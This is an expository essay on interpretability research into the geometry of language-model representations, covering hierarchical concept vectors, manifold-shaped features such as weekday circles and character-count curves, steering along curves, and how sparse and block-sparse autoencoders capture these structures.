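In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". The nonsense categories also formed polytopes and showed the same perpendicular pattern, as did animal categories with random, untrained token vectors. The polytopes are unsurprising, because any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron.

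A toy vocabulary from *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows how the right angles can arise. It has six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors are all perpendicular. The category "blegg" contains a, b and c, and "lant" contains only a. If each token vector has length 1 and the blegg vector is the average of its three token vectors, then the blegg vector's dot product with a and its squared length are both 1/3. The difference between the lant and blegg vectors is therefore perpendicular to the blegg vector, although both categories are meaningless. (The original example uses the sum of the three token vectors, for which this relation fails, but the average has the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires.) A real vocabulary has too many tokens for all of them to be exactly perpendicular, but random directions in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions nearly are, with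 cosines typically around 0.02 in magnitude.

High dimension alone can't explain the result. If "mammal" and "animal" were two unrelated perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between v_animal and v_mammal − v_animal would be −0.71, not 0. The made-up hierarchy also produces a right angle because "blegg" and "lant" share a token. Kiho Park makes a similar point in a reply and concedes that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines. Pairing concepts with random parents gave cosines that weren't close to zero. Shuffling the tokens but keeping the smaller lists inside the larger ones restored the right angles. When Park estimated the vectors from split data to remove this overlap, only the real concepts kept the right angles.

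Tokens for mammals share a component with tokens for other animals, so that part of the claim holds. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly uses a model's vectors to identify which concepts are kinds of others, and performs well above random baselines.

This structure doesn't require a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words appear near each other less often the further apart they are in WordNet. In their fitted formula, each step along the tree multiplies the association by about 0.29. The association is 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart, and 0.014 for "bird" and "flower", which are four steps apart. They proved that under this rule the main directions of variation separate broad branches before finer ones,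 such as plants from animals before birds from fish. The pattern appeared in simple word vectors and in Gemma, and vectors built from the formula alone also had nearly perpendicular parent and child differences.

These results do not show that activations form separate regions. They concern one fixed vector per token, not the activations that different contexts produce, and an association can weaken smoothly with distance without any gaps between groups of vectors. Tight groups of tokens at each category's corner of the polytope would be evidence of clusters, but Park notes that in practice the tokens are somewhat spread out.

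### Whether the regions are really separate

A mixture can fit activations well even if they don't form distinct regions, because enough bell curves can approximate any smooth cloud. For example, two equally common bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centers at −1 and 1 add up to a single hump. Yet the mixture assigns a point at 1 to the right-hand curve with 88% responsibility. A mixture can therefore assign activations mainly to one region even when no gap separates the regions.

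The fitted regions depend partly on the researchers' choices. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, the average distance between centers ranged from 72 to 144 depending on how training started, although some starting points gave clearly worse fits. Adding regions also kept reducing the reconstruction error, which fell from 1.10 to 0.90 to 0.80 in layer 6 of Gemma. If activations formed a fixed number of flat groups with at most ten dimensions each, the error should level off once the mixture had a region for every group. The error still fell between 8,000 and 32,000 regions, which suggests that either there are more than 8,000 such groups or the mixture is dividing larger continuous or curved structures.

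A stronger test would fit the same mixture to artificial activations without gaps. These could come from a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, as Abrahao showed for k-means clusters. A curved, connected surface would be a stricter control, because a mixture of flat regions should fit it better than a single Gaussian even though it has no gaps. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *The Geometry of Concepts* that sparse autoencoder directions that are often active together lie much closer together than they would in a random arrangement. This result doesn't rule out a continuous arrangement, and it concerns dictionary directions rather than activations.

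If neighboring regions are truly separate, there should also be gaps between them. One could project new activations from two regions onto the line between their centers and look for a dip in density near the middle. A dip would not be enough to show separation, because two arcs on opposite sides of a circle have empty space between them but connect through the other arcs. There would also have to be no chain of neighboring regions linking the two, and the same groups would have to reappear with different starting points and numbers of regions.

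If the regions for "happiness" and "surprise" appear to be separate, the most direct test would be to write new sentences that move from one emotion to the other in small steps. If the activations filled the space between the regions, that would show that the gap came from the choice of texts. If they jumped across the gap even as the steps became finer, the network itself would be creating the division.

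## Activations as sums of points on several manifolds

The sentence "It was 30 degrees on Tuesday" expresses both a temperature and a weekday. A model that assigns each activation to one region can capture only one of them unless it has a separate region for the combination. According to the main competing view, each concept has its own low-dimensional manifold in feature space, and the activation is the sum of one point from the temperature manifold and one from the weekday manifold, so it usually lies on neither.

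### A circle plus a line segment

Suppose one concept contributes a point (cos θ, sin θ, 0) on a circle, and another contributes a point (0, 0, t) on a line segment, with t between 1 and 3. The sum, (cos θ, sin θ, t), lies on a cylinder of radius 1 between the heights 1 and 3. The set of all such sums is the Minkowski sum of the circle and the segment. Its dimension is 1 + 1 = 2, and we can recover θ from the first two coordinates and t from the third.

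Recovery works because the segment's direction is independent of the circle's plane. If the segment ran along the x-axis, the sum would be (cos θ + t, sin θ, 0), which stays within that plane. Both θ = 0° with t = 1 and θ = 180° with t = 3 would then give (2, 0, 0), so no later layer could distinguish the two inputs.

Concepts can also be absent. An input with neither concept gives the origin, an input with only the first gives a point on the circle at height 0, and an input with only the second gives a point on the cylinder's axis. The possible activations therefore form a point, a circle, a segment and a cylinder, and no two touch. Each piece corresponds to a combination of concepts, as with a product of yes-or-no factors. The pieces are separate because t stays above 1. If t can shrink to 0, the cylinder reaches down to the circle and the segment reaches the origin.

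### Evidence for curved concepts

A concept that takes two numbers to describe may not need a two-dimensional manifold. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be reducible to two independent features, and dog breeds to a list of directions with only one active at a time. A circle is irreducible because its x and y coordinates constrain each other.

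To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay in order around a circle, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. For one weekday group, the plane's two coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits of information at every rotation, more than in typical groups. After intervening on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers concluded that the models use them to answer questions such as which day comes a given number of days after another.

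*Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B as seven clusters in a rough circle. A curve can be fitted through these clusters whether or not any activations lie between them. Engels and colleagues examined this question in Mistral 7B and report that its weekday circle reflects a continuous notion of time.

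In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains. The researchers averaged the activations in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six directions account for 95% of their variance. Ten dictionary features cover the curve. Each is active over a range such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and usually two are active at a time.

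A weighted sum of the activations also predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so someone who tried only a linear probe might have concluded that the count lies along one direction. One advantage of the curve is that it can hold 150 distinguishable positions with activations of similar size, whereas a straight line would need much larger activations at one end than at the other. Another is that a layer can rotate it. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the curve for the character count against a similar curve for the line width, so that the two match best when the line is nearly full.

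Removing the six-dimensional subspace hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation within those six dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. The model therefore uses the information in this subspace.

In the same study, the number of characters remaining on a line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces late in the network. If a 50-character line has reached 42 characters and the next word needs ten, only eight characters remain, so the model should break the line. If the activation is the sum of a point for the remaining space and a point for the word length, a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The researchers computed such a boundary from sums of average activations. On real activations, it separated line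 breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A sum is therefore a good approximation for these two quantities, at least for deciding whether to break the line.

### Steering along a curve

If a concept lies on a curve, a straight path between two of its values leaves the curve. Halfway between opposite points of a circle, the straight path reaches the center, which is equally far from every value. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested what a language model does on each kind of path. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve s(u) through the averages, where u is the position along the curve. The two paths from activation h₀ to h₁ are

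straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁)

where t runs from 0 to 1, and u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the two endpoints. The researchers replaced the model's activation with 50 points along each path and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers.

On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths it often jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens were sometimes more likely than any day. To measure how unusual the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's normal output probabilities and added up each path's distance from it. They also correlated distances between answers in feature space with distances along this output curve.

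| Task | Departure from normal outputs: curved path | Departure: straight path | Correlation: distance along the curve | Correlation: straight distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The distance along a curve from C to Q is the sum of the steps between neighboring letters. If the steps are about equally long in both spaces, both distances are roughly proportional to the number of letters in between. Even randomly placed points, joined in alphabetical order, would give a correlation close to 1.

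The steering result also follows partly from how the curve was constructed, because the curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday. A fairer comparison would be with a chain of short straight lines through the same averages. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, steered along such chains for concepts including temperature and color, and the outputs also changed smoothly. The benefit may therefore come mostly from passing through the intermediate values in order, and little from the exact shape of the curve between them.

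Wurgaft and colleagues' reverse experiment partly avoids this problem. They started from a path along the normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.47 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines.

Other experiments also found that steering along a curve works better than steering in a straight line. In a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, the straight path between two positions produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while the curved path moved the car smoothly uphill. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that straight steering pushed a language model's distribution over numbers far from the intended family of distributions, and that a fitted curve kept it much closer. According to *Curveball Steering* (2026), nonlinear steering is most effective where the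 manifold is strongly curved, so a straight direction may be good enough for many concepts.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested two-dimensional structures. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5-by-5 grid and gave a language model long sequences of words from random walks on the grid. The activations for the words formed a curved sheet laid out like the grid. Steering along one fitted coordinate changed the row but hardly affected the column. A sum of two manifolds predicts this independence, but a single two-dimensional manifold with suitable coordinates also allows it.

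### The additive mixture of manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues write the general model as

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_s

where each m is a point on a different concept's manifold, and the number s of concepts present in one input is far smaller than the number the network can represent. If every manifold is a ray, which consists of all positive multiples of one direction, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues had proposed a similar extension, in which each irreducible feature has its own nearly perpendicular subspace.

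Bhalla and colleagues use the formula as a working model without claiming that networks satisfy it. They describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope". In practice they mean "curved, low-dimensional structures that representations appear to lie on". They consider it an open problem whether the strict definition applies. Their examples from Llama 3.1 8B include years on a helix and colors on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl.

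A sparse autoencoder adds up straight directions, but it can still represent a curve, in one of three ways:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of directions spans the flat subspace that contains the curve, and the same group is active at every point.
- Shattering: each direction is active on only one stretch of the curve, as when one direction stands for Monday and another for Tuesday.
- Dilution: several directions are active at each point, their stretches overlap, and the whole group is much larger than the subspace requires.

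Shattering and dilution are both forms of "tiling", in which local detectors together cover the manifold. The ten character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are an example.

Bhalla and colleagues proved that capture is possible under three conditions. The manifold must lie in a k-dimensional subspace spanned by exactly k of the dictionary's directions. The cosine between any two directions in the dictionary must be less than 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. The autoencoder must also reconstruct the manifold with a small error λ. The k directions alone then reconstruct every point with an error of at most a constant times λ. For a circle, k is 2, so any two directions must be more than about 71° apart. For the six-dimensional character-count curve, they must be more than about 85° apart.

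The theorem concerns an idealized procedure that searches for the best directions for each activation. A trained encoder chooses them in a single step and may choose worse ones. The procedure also allows negative strengths, whereas ReLU allows only positive ones. Two directions with positive strengths reach less than half of their plane, so covering a circle around the origin takes at least three. Any three directions in a plane include two whose cosine is at least 1/2 in absolute value, which exceeds the limit of 1/3. A constant offset could shift the circle to where two directions are enough, but it would apply to every input. Ordinary sparse autoencoders are therefore poorly suited to meeting these conditions, even for a circle.

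In a test on artificial data, Bhalla and colleagues made each activation the sum of points from four of 48 known shapes, such as spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They varied how many dictionary entries could be active at once. Capture was best at about four entries, with shattering below that and dilution above it. Even then, four entries could not reproduce such a sum exactly, because four of these shapes together span ten or eleven dimensions on average.

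The dictionaries trained on Llama 3.1 8B mostly diluted the manifolds. Reconstructions kept improving well after the number of directions had passed the dimension of the manifold's subspace. Among the features for calendar years, some were active on every tenth year, apparently tracking the last digit, and others covered a decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a temperature scale with one feature for cold weather at one end and another for extreme heat at the other. Someone who reads the two labels separately could easily miss that both belong to one scale.

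Tiling may also explain why two training runs find different features, since each run can cut the same curve in different places. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different autoencoders, individual features matched poorly, but the autoencoders' overall descriptions of a given manifold agreed closely.

### Finding a manifold's features from co-firing

The directions that tile a manifold are scattered through the dictionary, so Bhalla and colleagues look for entries whose activity is related. They record each entry i as on (s_i = 1) or off (s_i = −1) and fit the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

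p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

The first sum runs over all pairs of entries and the second over all entries. The number h_i accounts for how often entry i is on, and J_ij measures the direct link between entries i and j, given the other entries. If entries for "snow" and "skiing" are related only because both tend to be on when a "winter" entry is on, their plain correlation is positive but their J is close to zero.

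Entries that capture a manifold together have positive links, while shattered entries have negative links because one is usually off when another is on. Dilution produces a mixture of both. The method therefore groups entries by the strength of their links and ignores the sign. In Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered groups for temperature, color and political bias, and an unexpected one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

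Bhalla and colleagues compared several measures of relatedness on nine features, three each for colors, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure of co-firing separated the three manifolds best, while the cosine similarity of the directions failed. The test was small, and Engels and colleagues did find circles using cosine similarity. Cosine similarity probably works when a manifold's directions lie close together along a curve and misses manifolds whose directions are more widely spaced. Dilution blurs the groups found by co-firing, and the trained dictionaries show mostly dilution. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround.

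### Manifolds that use up a dictionary

Tiling also takes up dictionary entries that could represent other features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) adapts Brill's scaling model to work out how an autoencoder should divide a fixed number of entries among the features in its data. A feature that is either on or off needs one entry, but a manifold can use many, because each extra entry allows a finer tiling. In one experiment, a single circle took up dozens of entries.

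Suppose the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the error on a manifold represented by n dictionary entries is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, refining the common manifolds eventually reduces the total error more than learning rare features does. The number of features found then grows in proportion to N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the total number of dictionary entries. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, a dictionary with 100 times as many entries finds about 29 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million entries found 3 million features.

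Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries have this problem, because nobody knows α or β for real activations. Their artificial manifolds stopped taking up more entries early on when the points also varied in distance from the center. Engels and colleagues saw such variation in the weekday feature, which makes it closer to a cone than a circle. Real manifolds may therefore take up fewer entries than a perfect circle would.

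### A subspace for each concept

Block-sparse featurizers don't require regrouping directions afterwards. In *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), the encoder computes a block of b numbers for each concept instead of a single strength. The length of a block, √(z₁² + … + z_b²), measures how strongly the concept is present, and only the k longest blocks stay active. If k is 1 and the blocks are (3, −4), with length 5, and (2, 2), with length about 2.8, only the first stays active. The decoder then adds 3 times the first direction of that block and −4 times its second. The numbers inside a block give a position within the concept's subspace, much as Brill's component features do.

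On artificial sums of known manifolds, the three versions recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each manifold's contribution, against a ceiling of 99%. An ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered 53%. The test favors blocks because the data matched their assumptions exactly.

The correct decomposition of real activations is unknown, so Fel and colleagues compared block sizes by how many bits it takes to describe the activations of the image model DINOv3 at a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits partly because it takes fewer bits to specify which parts of the dictionary are active. Choosing 4 of 1,000 blocks takes about 35 bits, compared with about 110 for choosing 12 of 3,000 separate directions. But larger blocks require more numbers per block, and the total number of bits was lowest for blocks of two to four dimensions.

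When the researchers allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block still used only two to four, as measured by the stable rank (the total variance divided by the variance along the largest direction). Like the participation ratio, the stable rank can differ from the intrinsic dimension.

InceptionV1, an older image classifier, illustrates the difference. Earlier researchers had found separate neurons and dictionary features for curved lines at different orientations, but a single block covers every orientation. As the line turns through 360°, the block's contribution circles once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These planes hold 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. If the first plane's variance is split evenly between two directions, the largest share in any direction is about 30%, so the stable rank is about 3.4. However, the block uses at least six dimensions,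 and orientation has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a block for pretzels in the image generator SDXL. Moving through the block's subspace produced pretzels with different twists and braids, which suggests that the block covers a range of pretzels rather than one typical example. The researchers do not expect blocks to suit every kind of model.

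### Sums of weighted averages

The Minkowski representation hypothesis replaces curves with flat-sided shapes. Fel, Wang and colleagues proposed it in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) for DINOv2, an earlier image model trained on unlabeled pictures. Each family of concepts has landmark points in feature space. For example, the animal family may include "rabbit" and "dog", and the position family may include "left", "center" and "right". Each active family contributes a weighted average of its landmarks, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and the activation is the sum of these averages. The activation for an image patch might combine almost pure "rabbit" with an equal mixture of "left" and "center".

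The possible averages of one family of landmarks fill its convex hull, a polytope with landmarks at its corners. This limits steering, because a concept is strongest at its landmark and moving further leaves the range of normal activations. Under the linear representation hypothesis, by contrast, one can keep strengthening a concept by moving further along its direction.

The design of transformers provides an argument for the hypothesis. An attention head computes a "value" vector for every patch and outputs a softmax-weighted average of these vectors, so its output lies in their convex hull. The layer then adds up the outputs of its heads. However, this is true of any transformer, trained or untrained. The value vectors also change from image to image, while the hypothesis requires fixed landmarks, and other parts of the network transform the sums further. Attention therefore makes the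 structure possible but does not show that concepts have it.

Fel and colleagues report three signs of the structure in DINOv2 and call them "compatible evidence, not proof". The first sign is that straight paths between the activations of two patches quickly moved away from the data, while paths that hopped between neighboring activations stayed close. But a sum of convex sets is convex, so straight paths should stay inside the sum when the same families are active in both patches. The hopping paths stay close to the data because they consist of data points.

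The second sign is that weighted averages of about ten landmarks reconstructed the patches of an image as accurately as a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions. However, each image had its own landmarks. Ten points span at most nine dimensions, so nine principal components of the same patches would reconstruct them at least as accurately. The result mainly shows that the patches of one image occupy few dimensions. The third sign is that the landmarks formed groups that were active together. These groups became visible after the researchers sorted the landmarks with a clustering algorithm, which can make blocks appear even in data without sharp groups.

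Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations of one layer may not be enough to identify the families. A regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments, but also of two triangles, one of them upside down. Activations that fill a hexagon could therefore come from three families with two landmarks each or from two families with three landmarks each. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to decide between such possibilities.

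### One region or several points

The additive model predicts that changing "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" in "It was 30 degrees on Tuesday" will move the activation by the same vector whether the temperature is 30 degrees or 5. A model that assigns each activation to one region does not predict this. If its regions are compact, it could need 35 of them to cover seven weekdays and five temperature ranges, while the additive model needs only seven points for the days and five for the temperatures.

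A mixture of factor analyzers can partly reproduce a sum. It could have one region per weekday, each with a local direction for temperature, but it would have to learn that direction seven times. It would be evidence for addition if the fitted regions for different weekdays had the same local directions, while separate regions would be the better description if the directions differed from day to day.

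Region centers cannot represent single concepts if the activations are sums. In the cylinder example, every point is at least 1 away from the circle, so a center placed among the activations always represents a particular combination of both concepts. Bhalla and colleagues proved this for any two manifolds in perpendicular subspaces, as long as the second stays away from the origin. Subspace clustering has a related limitation because it gives each point a single label.

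In the artificial test of block-sparse featurizers, the mixture of factor analyzers recovered only 38% of the variance of each manifold's contribution. Its responsibilities sum to 1, so when two concepts are both present, it treats this as uncertainty about which one is present. When the researchers summed its regions' contributions instead of averaging them, the figure rose to 88%. The mixture had evidently found most of the right subspaces but combined them incorrectly.

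Results on real activations are less clear. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues' mixture explained about 55% of the variance, while the sparse autoencoders in their main experiments explained at least 85%. But Shafran and colleagues' own comparison was evenly split, and even a good reconstruction would not settle the question.

Inputs can lie on separate manifolds even if each activation is a sum of points on several manifolds. Suppose each photograph in a dataset shows one cat or one truck, the lighting varies, and the cat and truck images lie on separate manifolds in input space. The activation of a cat photograph could be the sum of a point on a "cat" manifold and a point on a "lighting" manifold, and the activation of a truck photograph could be the sum of a point on a "truck" manifold and a point on the same "lighting" manifold. The cat and truck activations can then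 still form two separate pieces.

Photographs of a cat in front of a truck would add all three contributions and could form a third piece. If the dataset also showed the cat gradually walking out of the frame, the cat's contribution would have to change continuously into whatever the network computes for a truck alone, and the third piece would join the truck piece.
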